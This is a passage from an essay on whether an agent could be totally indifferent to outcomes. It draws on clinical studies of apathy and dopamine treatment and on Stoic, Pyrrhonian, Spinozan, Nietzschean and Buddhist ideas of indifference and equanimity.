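*Why Don't You Try Harder?* describes a related pattern in people with major depression. Emotional pictures made them squeeze harder, but larger sums of money did not, although they felt they had made more effort when more money was at stake.

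### How much is an apple worth?

Auto-activation deficit is rare, so most of the evidence on motivation comes from people with milder, more common kinds of apathy. *Distinct effects of apathy and dopamine on effort-based decision-making in Parkinson's disease* (Le Heron, Plant and colleagues, 2018) tested 39 people with Parkinson's disease, 21 of them apathetic, and 32 healthy people of similar age. On each of 180 trials, participants saw a tree with between one and fifteen apples, each supposedly worth a penny. To get the apples, they had to squeeze a grip with a force set between 10% and 80% of their maximum. If they declined, they had to wait just as long, so declining saved them effort but no time.

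The apathetic patients accepted a smaller share of offers, 15 percentage points below the healthy group and 10 below the other patients. They mostly turned down small rewards, especially those that were easy to earn. For large rewards, they were as willing to work hard as the other patients. Once they accepted an offer, they squeezed just as hard.

Costello, Yamamori and colleagues (2025), in *Impaired reward sensitivity in Parkinson's depression is unresponsive to dopamine treatment*, used a similar task with 125 people: 31 with Parkinson's disease and depression, 31 with Parkinson's disease only, 34 with depression only, and 29 with neither. They modelled the probability that someone accepts an offer as

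*P*(accept) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*b* + ρ*R* + ε*E*))).

*R* is the reward and *E* is the effort required. ρ measures how strongly rewards attract the person, and ε, which is normally negative, measures how strongly effort deters her. The term *b* is her general tendency to say yes.

People with both Parkinson's disease and depression had the lowest reward sensitivity (ρ). Their average was 0.40 below that of the healthy group, 0.45 below that of people with Parkinson's disease only, and 0.24 below that of people with depression only. The groups did not differ significantly in how much effort put them off.

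If a totally indifferent pilot played this game, ρ and ε would both be zero. Her chance of accepting would be 1/(1 + exp(−*b*)) for every offer, whether twelve apples for a light squeeze or three for a very hard one. She might accept everything or nothing, depending on *b*, but we could not infer *b* from what she wanted. The participants, by contrast, accepted more offers as the reward rose and far fewer as the effort rose, across the groups.

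A newer study suggests that apathy may also affect how people reach a decision. In *Amotivation associated with altered latent effort‐based decision‐making processes*, Morris, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) gave the apple task to 37 people with Alzheimer's disease, 52 with Parkinson's disease and 21 healthy people. Their model, like the one Maoz and colleagues used for key presses, treats deciding as a running total that must reach a threshold. In less motivated people, the total grew more slowly and had further to go to reach the threshold, and they were also biased toward rejecting offers.

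Researchers disagree about what apathetic people weigh differently. *Apathy in older adults is associated with selective overweighting of effort* (2026) found that apathetic older people gave too much weight to effort when choosing between everyday activities. Le Heron and colleagues had found the apathetic patients less sensitive to effort than the others. The studies tested different people on different tasks, and "apathy" may cover several conditions. *Characterization of reward and effort mechanisms in apathy* distinguishes blunted emotion, trouble forming plans, and a loss of self-generated action, which includes auto-activation deficit.

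### Can treatment bring motivation back?

*Dopamine reverses reward insensitivity in apathy following globus pallidus lesions* (Adam, Leff and colleagues, 2013) describes KD, a 41-year-old man who became apathetic after strokes damaged part of his basal ganglia on both sides. He had been outgoing, but he lost his job and lacked the impetus even to claim unemployment benefit. He had been keen on music, but after moving flat he never set up his stereo because he "couldn't be bothered". He spent most of the day waiting for his flatmates to come home and cook. None of the usual measures indicated that he was depressed.

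In one test, he had to look as quickly as possible at a target that appeared on the left or the right. Only one side paid money, and it paid more for faster responses. Healthy people looked slightly faster at the paying side. KD did not until he took drugs that act on the dopamine system:

| | Paying side | Other side |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy volunteers | 206 ms | 219 ms |
| KD before treatment | 235 ms | 236 ms |
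| KD an hour after one dose of levodopa | 211 ms | 238 ms |
| KD on ropinirole | 183 ms | 208 ms |

When he stopped taking levodopa for four weeks, the difference between the two sides was no longer significant, so practice probably doesn't explain it. On ropinirole, his score on an apathy scale fell from 8 out of 12 to 4, within the normal range. He talked more, took an interest in what was going on around him, and found a job. But he was only one patient, and the researchers did not compare the drugs with a placebo in his case.

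Dopamine drugs don't help everyone. In Le Heron and colleagues' study, the drugs increased the proportion of offers patients accepted by 6 percentage points, but apathetic patients still tended to turn down small rewards. Costello and colleagues found that the drugs raised ρ by 0.29 in people who had Parkinson's disease without depression. In those who were also depressed, the change was 0.03, which was not significant.

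Other treatments have had mixed results in small trials. According to *Neuropsychiatric disorders in Parkinson’s disease* (2025), the drug rivastigmine reduced apathy more than a placebo did in a trial of 31 patients, but there are still no treatment guidelines. *Non-Pharmacological Interventions for Managing Apathy in Older Adults with Neurocognitive Disorders* (2026) describes two trials of brain stimulation in people with Alzheimer's disease. In one, with 20 participants, magnetic stimulation reduced apathy more than a sham treatment did. In the other, with 40, electrical stimulation had no significant effect. *Advances in the study of apathy related to cerebral small vessel disease* (2025) cites a trial of methylphenidate that lowered apathy without improving patients' daily activities or quality of life, so a better score on an apathy scale apparently doesn't guarantee that someone does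 more.

### What have these patients lost?

People with auto-activation deficit are still agents. When the researchers asked them to squeeze with a certain force, the patients adjusted their grip to match. If someone had asked why they were squeezing, "because you told me to" would have been a good answer, so they pass Anscombe's test for intentional action.

KD's recovery doesn't settle whether he had the capacity to look for work all along, because the drug may have restored it. What patients can do on request, without treatment, is better evidence that they have kept the capacity to act.

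They do seem to stop exercising it for long periods. Ferrero's sailor is still acting when she lets the wind fill her sails, because she is ready to step in if something goes wrong. The young woman on the beach felt something going wrong and did not step in. She could have moved, but her hours in the sun hardly seem like something she was doing.

Patients with the condition seem to have lost the ordinary route from thinking "this would be worth having" to doing something about it. A request can still get them to act, and occasionally so can seeing someone. Most descriptions say that patients have lost *self-started* action, which is close but doesn't fit a few details. Some patients develop compulsions that nobody asks them to perform, such as counting the ceiling tiles over and over, and Mr M. swam when he saw his daughter, without being told to. In the money task, the patients failed to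 squeeze harder for more money even though the researchers prompted every squeeze.

Losing that route seriously reduces a person's self-governance. Korsgaard's Harriet lets Emma decide for her, but she at least goes to Emma and asks, whereas Mr M. had to wait for his family to come to him. He also seems not to have cared, in Frankfurt's sense, about most of what he used to want, since he didn't try to regain his old enthusiasm.

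### Why they are not totally indifferent

The apathetic people in the apple studies clearly had preferences. They would work hard for a large reward, and when they turned down a penny, they presumably preferred to rest.

The patients with auto-activation deficit come closer to total indifference. However, their skin responded to money, and they can still judge that one thing is worse than another. A retired teacher with the condition called her nephew's death "quite tragic", though she said it would once have devastated her and now wasn't such a big deal. The police officer may have been indifferent between dishes, but he may just as well never have compared them. Someone who is thinking about nothing is not, at that moment, finding all outcomes equal. (Nor does an empty mind show that he has no preferences, since people keep theirs while they are asleep.)

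We therefore can't use these patients to predict that a totally indifferent pilot would sit still. Their inactivity may come from damage to the mechanisms that turn values into action, and hers could be intact. She would have no values to act on, but she might still act from habit.

The best guide to a living being that has stopped caring about outcomes may be a university professor whom neurologists in Marseille followed for more than seven years after small strokes in his basal ganglia. He could sit in front of his doctor indefinitely, waiting for the first question. Yet he got up in the morning, went to board meetings and occasionally taught. He said he had no appetite and ate on principle, and that he did things because he ought to, not because he liked them. If his account was accurate, he acted for years with very little desire to do anything. But he had to force himself out of bed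 and did so because he thought he ought to, so he can't have been indifferent to whether he got up.

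## Is calm acceptance of whatever happens the same as indifference?

The professor in Marseille had no appetite and ate on principle. The ancient Stoics thought a wise person would also eat without regarding food, or even her own survival, as good for her. But she would look after her health energetically and would not have to force herself out of bed. Their critics thought this made no sense, because someone who gains nothing from being healthy has no reason to look after her health.

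### Selecting health without calling it good

The Stoics, whose school Zeno of Citium founded in Athens around 300 BCE, held that only virtue is good and only vice is bad. They called health, wealth and life "indifferent", along with sickness, poverty and death. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on Stoicism, they argued that something good always benefits and never harms, just as something hot always heats and never chills. Wealth and health do neither, so they are not good. On this view, a virtuous man is as happy on the rack as he was before the torture.

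Most Stoics thought that health has a kind of value and that in normal circumstances we should select it over sickness. A wise woman will eat salad and exercise, although becoming healthy will not make her any happier. Only a few things, such as the number of hairs on her head, give her no reason to select one option over another. So a Stoic can call health "indifferent" and still rank it above sickness and select it nearly every time.

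In *De Finibus*, a dialogue from 45 BCE, the Roman statesman Cicero gives Zeno's explanation of the terms. At a royal court, people say that the ministers who rank just below the king have been "promoted", but nobody says this of the king himself. Virtue is like the king and health is like a minister, except that health never gets any closer to the top, because no amount of it adds up to a good.

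Critics replied that if health contributes to happiness, it is a good under another name. If it doesn't, but we should pursue it anyway, they argued, then the Stoics were wrong that happiness is the only goal of action. Plutarch repeats an older joke comparing Zeno to a man who could sell his sour wine neither as wine nor as vinegar.

Klein, in *Making Sense of Stoic Indifferents*, proposes a way out. He suggests that health gives the wise person evidence about what to do, and is not a goal of hers at all. The reasoning runs roughly like this:

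1. Her only goal is to act as nature requires. The Stoics thought that a rational god, Zeus, orders nature for the best.
2. She can't see the whole of nature's plan.
3. Nature usually allots health to living things, so pursuing health is usually what the plan requires of her.
4. She therefore pursues it until she learns that the plan requires something else.

This fits a remark by Chrysippus, the third head of the school, which the later Stoic Epictetus quotes. Chrysippus said that as long as the future was unclear to him, he would hold to what was natural, but if he knew he was fated to be ill now, he would even seek illness.

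Klein admits that his account is a reconstruction and that no surviving text fully states it. The account also depends on the Stoics' god, because without a plan behind nature, the fact that animals are usually healthy is no evidence that anyone should try to be healthy.

### Aristo's wise man

Zeno's pupil Aristo of Chios refused to rank health above sickness. The encyclopedia article *Aristo of Chios (Third Century BCE)* describes him as an unorthodox Stoic who later founded his own school. He held that everything between virtue and vice was equal in value. According to Sextus Empiricus, he argued that calling health "preferred" is more or less calling it good.

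Sextus also reports Aristo's argument that health has no fixed advantage over sickness. If a tyrant forced healthy men into a service that would kill them and let the sick go free, a wise man would choose sickness. Aristo compared this choice to spelling, where we put D first in "Dion" and I first in "Ion" though neither letter is better than the other.

Cicero's Stoic speaker answers that if everything were absolutely indifferent, life would fall into confusion and wisdom would have no task. Wisdom includes the skill of selecting well, and nobody can select well among things when there is no difference between them. Chrysippus had made a similar case, asking what material virtue would have to work with if he abandoned nature. Cicero reports that he also argued that Aristo's view would end all care for health, property and the state.

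Aristo had at least two possible answers. In a passage from the ancient biographer Diogenes Laertius that Quotewise reprints, Aristo compares the wise man to a good actor, who can play King Agamemnon or the ugly common soldier Thersites equally well. An actor has plenty to do whichever part he gets. But somebody has to give him the part and write the lines, and Aristo doesn't explain who does this for the wise man.

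Cicero reports another answer, that the wise man desires whatever occurs to his mind. This is close to picking, since the wise man can take health today and sickness tomorrow without thinking either is better. Cicero considers this answer an improvement on Pyrrho, who he thinks left nothing to desire except virtue. But he complains that the answer has lost all connection with nature.

The spelling example is the most promising reply, but it relies on having a goal. We put D first because we want to write "Dion". The man who selects sickness presumably does so to stay alive, but for Aristo being alive is no better than being dead, so Aristo still needs a goal that makes the choice matter.

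Aristo could say that the wise man is trying to be virtuous. Aristo was not indifferent to everything, since he ranked virtue above vice, and virtue might limit what his wise man is willing to do. But many virtues seem to depend on other things being worth having. The Stoics thought justice requires giving each person the right share of things like wealth and safety. If a passenger is no worse off drowned than rescued, it is hard to see why justice would require a pilot to turn the boat around.

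### The archer

Cicero's Stoic speaker compares the wise person to someone aiming a spear or an arrow at a mark. The archer does everything he can to aim straight, and doing this is his ultimate end. Hitting the mark is something for him to select but not to desire. The two ends come apart when luck intervenes:

| What happens | If his end is to hit | If his end is to shoot well |
|---|---|---|
| He shoots well and hits | success | success |
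| He shoots well, but a gust carries the arrow wide | failure | success |
| He shoots carelessly, but a gust carries the arrow to the mark | success | failure |
| He shoots carelessly and misses | failure | failure |

The Stoic archer can accept a miss without lowering his standards, because his goal is to shoot well, and a gust that blows the arrow off course doesn't change how well he shot. He does not accept everything, since he would be dissatisfied with a careless shot even if it hit. A totally indifferent archer would neither succeed nor fail, whether he shot carefully or carelessly and whether he hit or missed.

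This is how a pilot can steer firmly for harbour 2 and still be content when a storm drives her to harbour 7. The Stoics would add that she has failed as a pilot. Cicero's speaker says that wisdom is more like dancing, whose end is the dancing itself, than like seamanship or medicine, whose ends lie outside the skill, in a safe arrival or a cured patient. So a Stoic pilot may miss her harbour and still have lived that day perfectly well.

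The Stoics also allowed the wise to make plans that allow for failure. Seneca, writing in the first century CE, recommends thinking "I will sail unless something happens." Someone who intends this is still committed to sailing, so she gets the boat ready and puts to sea if she can. Her intention resembles one of Cohen and Levesque's persistent goals, which an agent may drop once it believes the goal is impossible.

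Carneades, who led Plato's Academy in the second century BCE and was a leading critic of the Stoics, held that every skill must aim at something other than its own exercise. An archer with no target could not aim well or badly. This seems right, but it shows only that the archer needs a target, not that he must care about hitting it. A woman playing chess with her daughter may try hard to win, because otherwise it would be a poor game, and be just as happy to lose.

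The harder problem is where the mark comes from. The rules of chess define winning for the mother, and the Stoics thought that nature determined what they should select. A totally indifferent archer would have to pick his own mark. He might then make it his end to shoot well at it, which would concern only his own act.

Such an archer can't rank all *outcomes* as equal if he cares about shooting well in Frankfurt's sense, because he would prefer futures in which he still cared about it. The Stoics had a partial answer. They denied that virtue makes anyone happier by lasting longer, so their wise person need not prefer a long life of shooting well to a short one. But she would presumably prefer either life to one in which she became vicious, so her indifference isn't quite total.

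### Can a sceptic get out of bed?

The Pyrrhonian sceptics took their name from Pyrrho, who lived about a generation before Zeno. Most of what we know about their position comes from Sextus Empiricus, a doctor who probably lived in the second or third century CE. Faced with a question such as whether health is good by nature, a sceptic looks for equally convincing arguments on both sides and then suspends judgement.

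Suspending judgement about whether health is better than sickness is different from thinking they are equal, as Aristo did. It is also different from never having thought about the question. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sextus Empiricus* (2014), a sceptic must have considered both sides. She has compared health and sickness without concluding that either is better or that they are equal.

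Her opponents charged her with *apraxia*, or inactivity. In Sextus's version of the charge, which Grgić (2016) sets out in *Apraxia, Appearances, and Beliefs*, all of life involves choosing some things and avoiding others. If choosing something requires judging that it is good, a person who suspends judgement about what is good can't choose, and will stay fixed "like some vegetable". If she does choose, she must have stopped being a sceptic. Suppose a tyrant orders her to commit an atrocity and will torture her if she refuses. Her opponents say that whether she obeys or refuses, she reveals what she really thinks is bad.

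Sextus replies that sceptics act on appearances, meaning how things strike them, without any view about how things really are. He lists four sources of ordinary conduct:

- **Nature** gives the sceptic the ability to perceive and think.
- **Feelings** drive her, so that hunger leads her to food and thirst to drink.
- **Laws and customs** lead her to treat piety as good in everyday life.
- **Training** teaches her a trade.

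Sextus says that a sceptic in a tyrant's power will perhaps do what the laws and customs she grew up with suggest. He adds that she will bear the situation more easily than other people because she does not also believe that it is bad by nature.

Thorsrud, in *The (ordinary) life of a Pyrrhonist*, distinguishes two ways to defend the sceptic. We can deny that action needs belief, or accept that it does and allow her some beliefs. Michael Frede took roughly the second line. If a sceptic comes in from the street and we ask whether it is still raining, she will say yes like anybody else, but mean only that it seems so to her. Grgić thinks Sextus did neither, and instead refused to describe what sceptics do in terms of belief at all, because the idea that action must come from beliefs is one more philosophical theory.

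However, appearances don't always settle what to do. Grgić imagines a sceptic who is hungry and sees a sandwich, but grew up with a law against eating on that day. Sextus's list includes both her hunger and the law, but doesn't rank one above the other. Even without a conflict, an appearance isn't enough for action. A sceptic who feels hot can't help agreeing that she feels hot, but moving into the shade is a further step.

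Sextus takes for granted that thirst will lead to drinking. In a healthy person it usually does, but in patients with auto-activation deficit, a feeling may not lead to action. The young woman on the beach felt the sun burning her and stayed where she was.

The healthy sceptic seems to be an agent, not something that merely responds, as a knee responds to a tap. A sceptic who had trained as a ship's pilot would check the tide, allow for the wind and change course if a sandbank had moved, and she could explain why. O'Brien's cat does no more than this when it notices the dog and gives up the hunt, and it probably has no theory of the good either.

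It is less clear that the sceptic governs herself. She follows her city's customs because they are the ones she has, without endorsing them. If she had grown up where custom required obeying tyrants, she would presumably have carried out the atrocity and borne that calmly too.

Sextus's defence does not help a totally indifferent being, because it relies on the sceptic's customs, her trade and her ordinary wants, most of which she keeps. She gives up the opinion that hunger is bad, but she still feels hungry and looks for food. She also wants tranquillity. Sextus says that sceptics first hoped to get it by answering the questions that troubled them, but it came unexpectedly when they gave up. He compares them to the painter Apelles, who failed to paint the foam on a horse's mouth, threw his sponge at the picture, and so produced the foam.

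### Accepting oneself

Spinoza's *Ethics* (1677) calls *acquiescentia in se ipso* the highest good we can hope for. Translators have rendered the phrase as "self-esteem" or "self-contentment". Frankfurt prefers the more literal "acquiescence to oneself", which he takes to mean willingly accepting the motives behind one's actions, perhaps without enthusiasm. He thinks acquiescence is so valuable because people, unlike other animals, can step back from their own desires and turn against them, and acquiescence repairs this division.

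On this reading, a person accepts herself as she is now, not what happens to her. Frankfurt says her life may still contain terrible suffering, disappointment and failure. She must still have her preferences, because they are what she accepts. A pilot who is wholeheartedly set on reaching harbour 2 has the acquiescence Frankfurt describes, even if she curses the storm that keeps her out.

Frankfurt's version is rather weaker than Spinoza's. Elsewhere in the *Ethics*, Spinoza defines this state as a joy that arises when someone considers himself and his own power of acting. This joy is more than an absence of inner conflict. Frankfurt says people sometimes consent to their own motives with "weary resignation", and it's hard to find Spinoza's joy in that.

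At the end of the fourth part of the book, Spinoza also says that we will calmly bear things that go against our interests if we know that we have done our part and could not have avoided them. He still describes these things as against our interests, and his calm person, like the Stoic archer, has tried for something and missed.

### Loving what happens

Friedrich Nietzsche's ideal went beyond calm acceptance. In *The Gay Science* (1882), he resolved to learn to see what is necessary in things as beautiful, and called this *amor fati*, the love of fate. In *Ecce Homo*, written in 1888, he says that a great human being wants nothing to be different, in the future, in the past or in all eternity, and loves what is necessary rather than merely bearing it.

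Loving one's fate is very different from indifference. Suppose the pilot has docked at harbour 5, and a spirit offers her a euro to change the past so that she docked at harbour 3 instead. She would accept if she were indifferent between the two and liked money. But if she loves her fate, she will refuse, because she wants things to be exactly as they are. Had she docked at harbour 3, she would also refuse to exchange it for harbour 5. She never ranks the two equally, but which one she ranks higher depends on where she is.

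A preference like this can't help her steer, because she knows before setting out that she will love whichever of the eight harbours she reaches. She also needs ordinary preferences to choose a course, and Nietzsche had many. In the chapter of *Ecce Homo* that ends with the love of fate, he first gives firm opinions about food, warns against coffee, and lists cities with suitably dry air.

He had even mocked the Stoics in *Beyond Good and Evil* (1886) for wanting to live according to nature. He wrote that nature is boundlessly indifferent, while living means valuing, preferring and wanting to be different from nature. That view of living seems to conflict with wanting nothing to be different. The conflict is mild when it concerns the past, because the pilot's own struggles are part of what happened. She can love the whole night she fought to reach harbour 2 and failed, including how badly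 she wanted to reach it.

It is harder to love the future in this way. Tonight she wants to reach harbour 2, but if she is going to end up at harbour 7, she is also supposed to want that. Perhaps she can manage both only because she doesn't know where she will end up. Chrysippus similarly pursued health as long as he didn't know what was coming.

### Equanimity toward others

Buddhist writers recognized that calm can look like indifference. Equanimity (*upekkhā* in Pali) is the last of four attitudes they recommend cultivating toward all living beings, after loving-kindness, compassion, and joy at other people's happiness. In *The Path of Purification*, the fifth-century commentator Buddhaghosa gives each attitude a "far enemy", which is its opposite, and a "near enemy", which is easy to mistake for it. The far enemies of equanimity are greed and resentment. Its near enemy is the indifference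 of someone who doesn't notice or understand what is in front of him.

Buddhaghosa illustrates the four attitudes with a mother who has four sons. She wants the small child to grow up, the sick one to get well, and the one in the prime of youth to enjoy it for a long time. The fourth is busy with his own affairs, and she doesn't worry about him. She still loves him, and we would expect her to want him well if he fell ill.

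Equanimity therefore concerns other people as well as one's own gains and losses. Bhikkhu Bodhi, an American monk and translator, describes it as an evenness of mind that praise and blame can't upset, and denies that it means being unconcerned about others. A nurse with equanimity, for example, would look after a patient she dislikes as carefully as one she is fond of, and could go on to the next bed if one of them died. She wants both to live, but has lost, or is trying to lose, the craving and resentment that would make her worse at helping them.

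It is harder to say whether someone who has completed the Buddhist path still has preferences, because such a person has no craving left. Buddhist texts distinguish craving from a simple wish to act, which can be wholesome. In one discourse in the Pali scriptures, the Buddha reflects just after his awakening that his teaching is hard to understand and that explaining it would be tiring, and his mind inclines toward doing nothing. The god Brahmā Sahampati then begs him to teach, since some people have only a little dust in their eyes. The Buddha looks over the world out of compassion, sees that this is true, and agrees.
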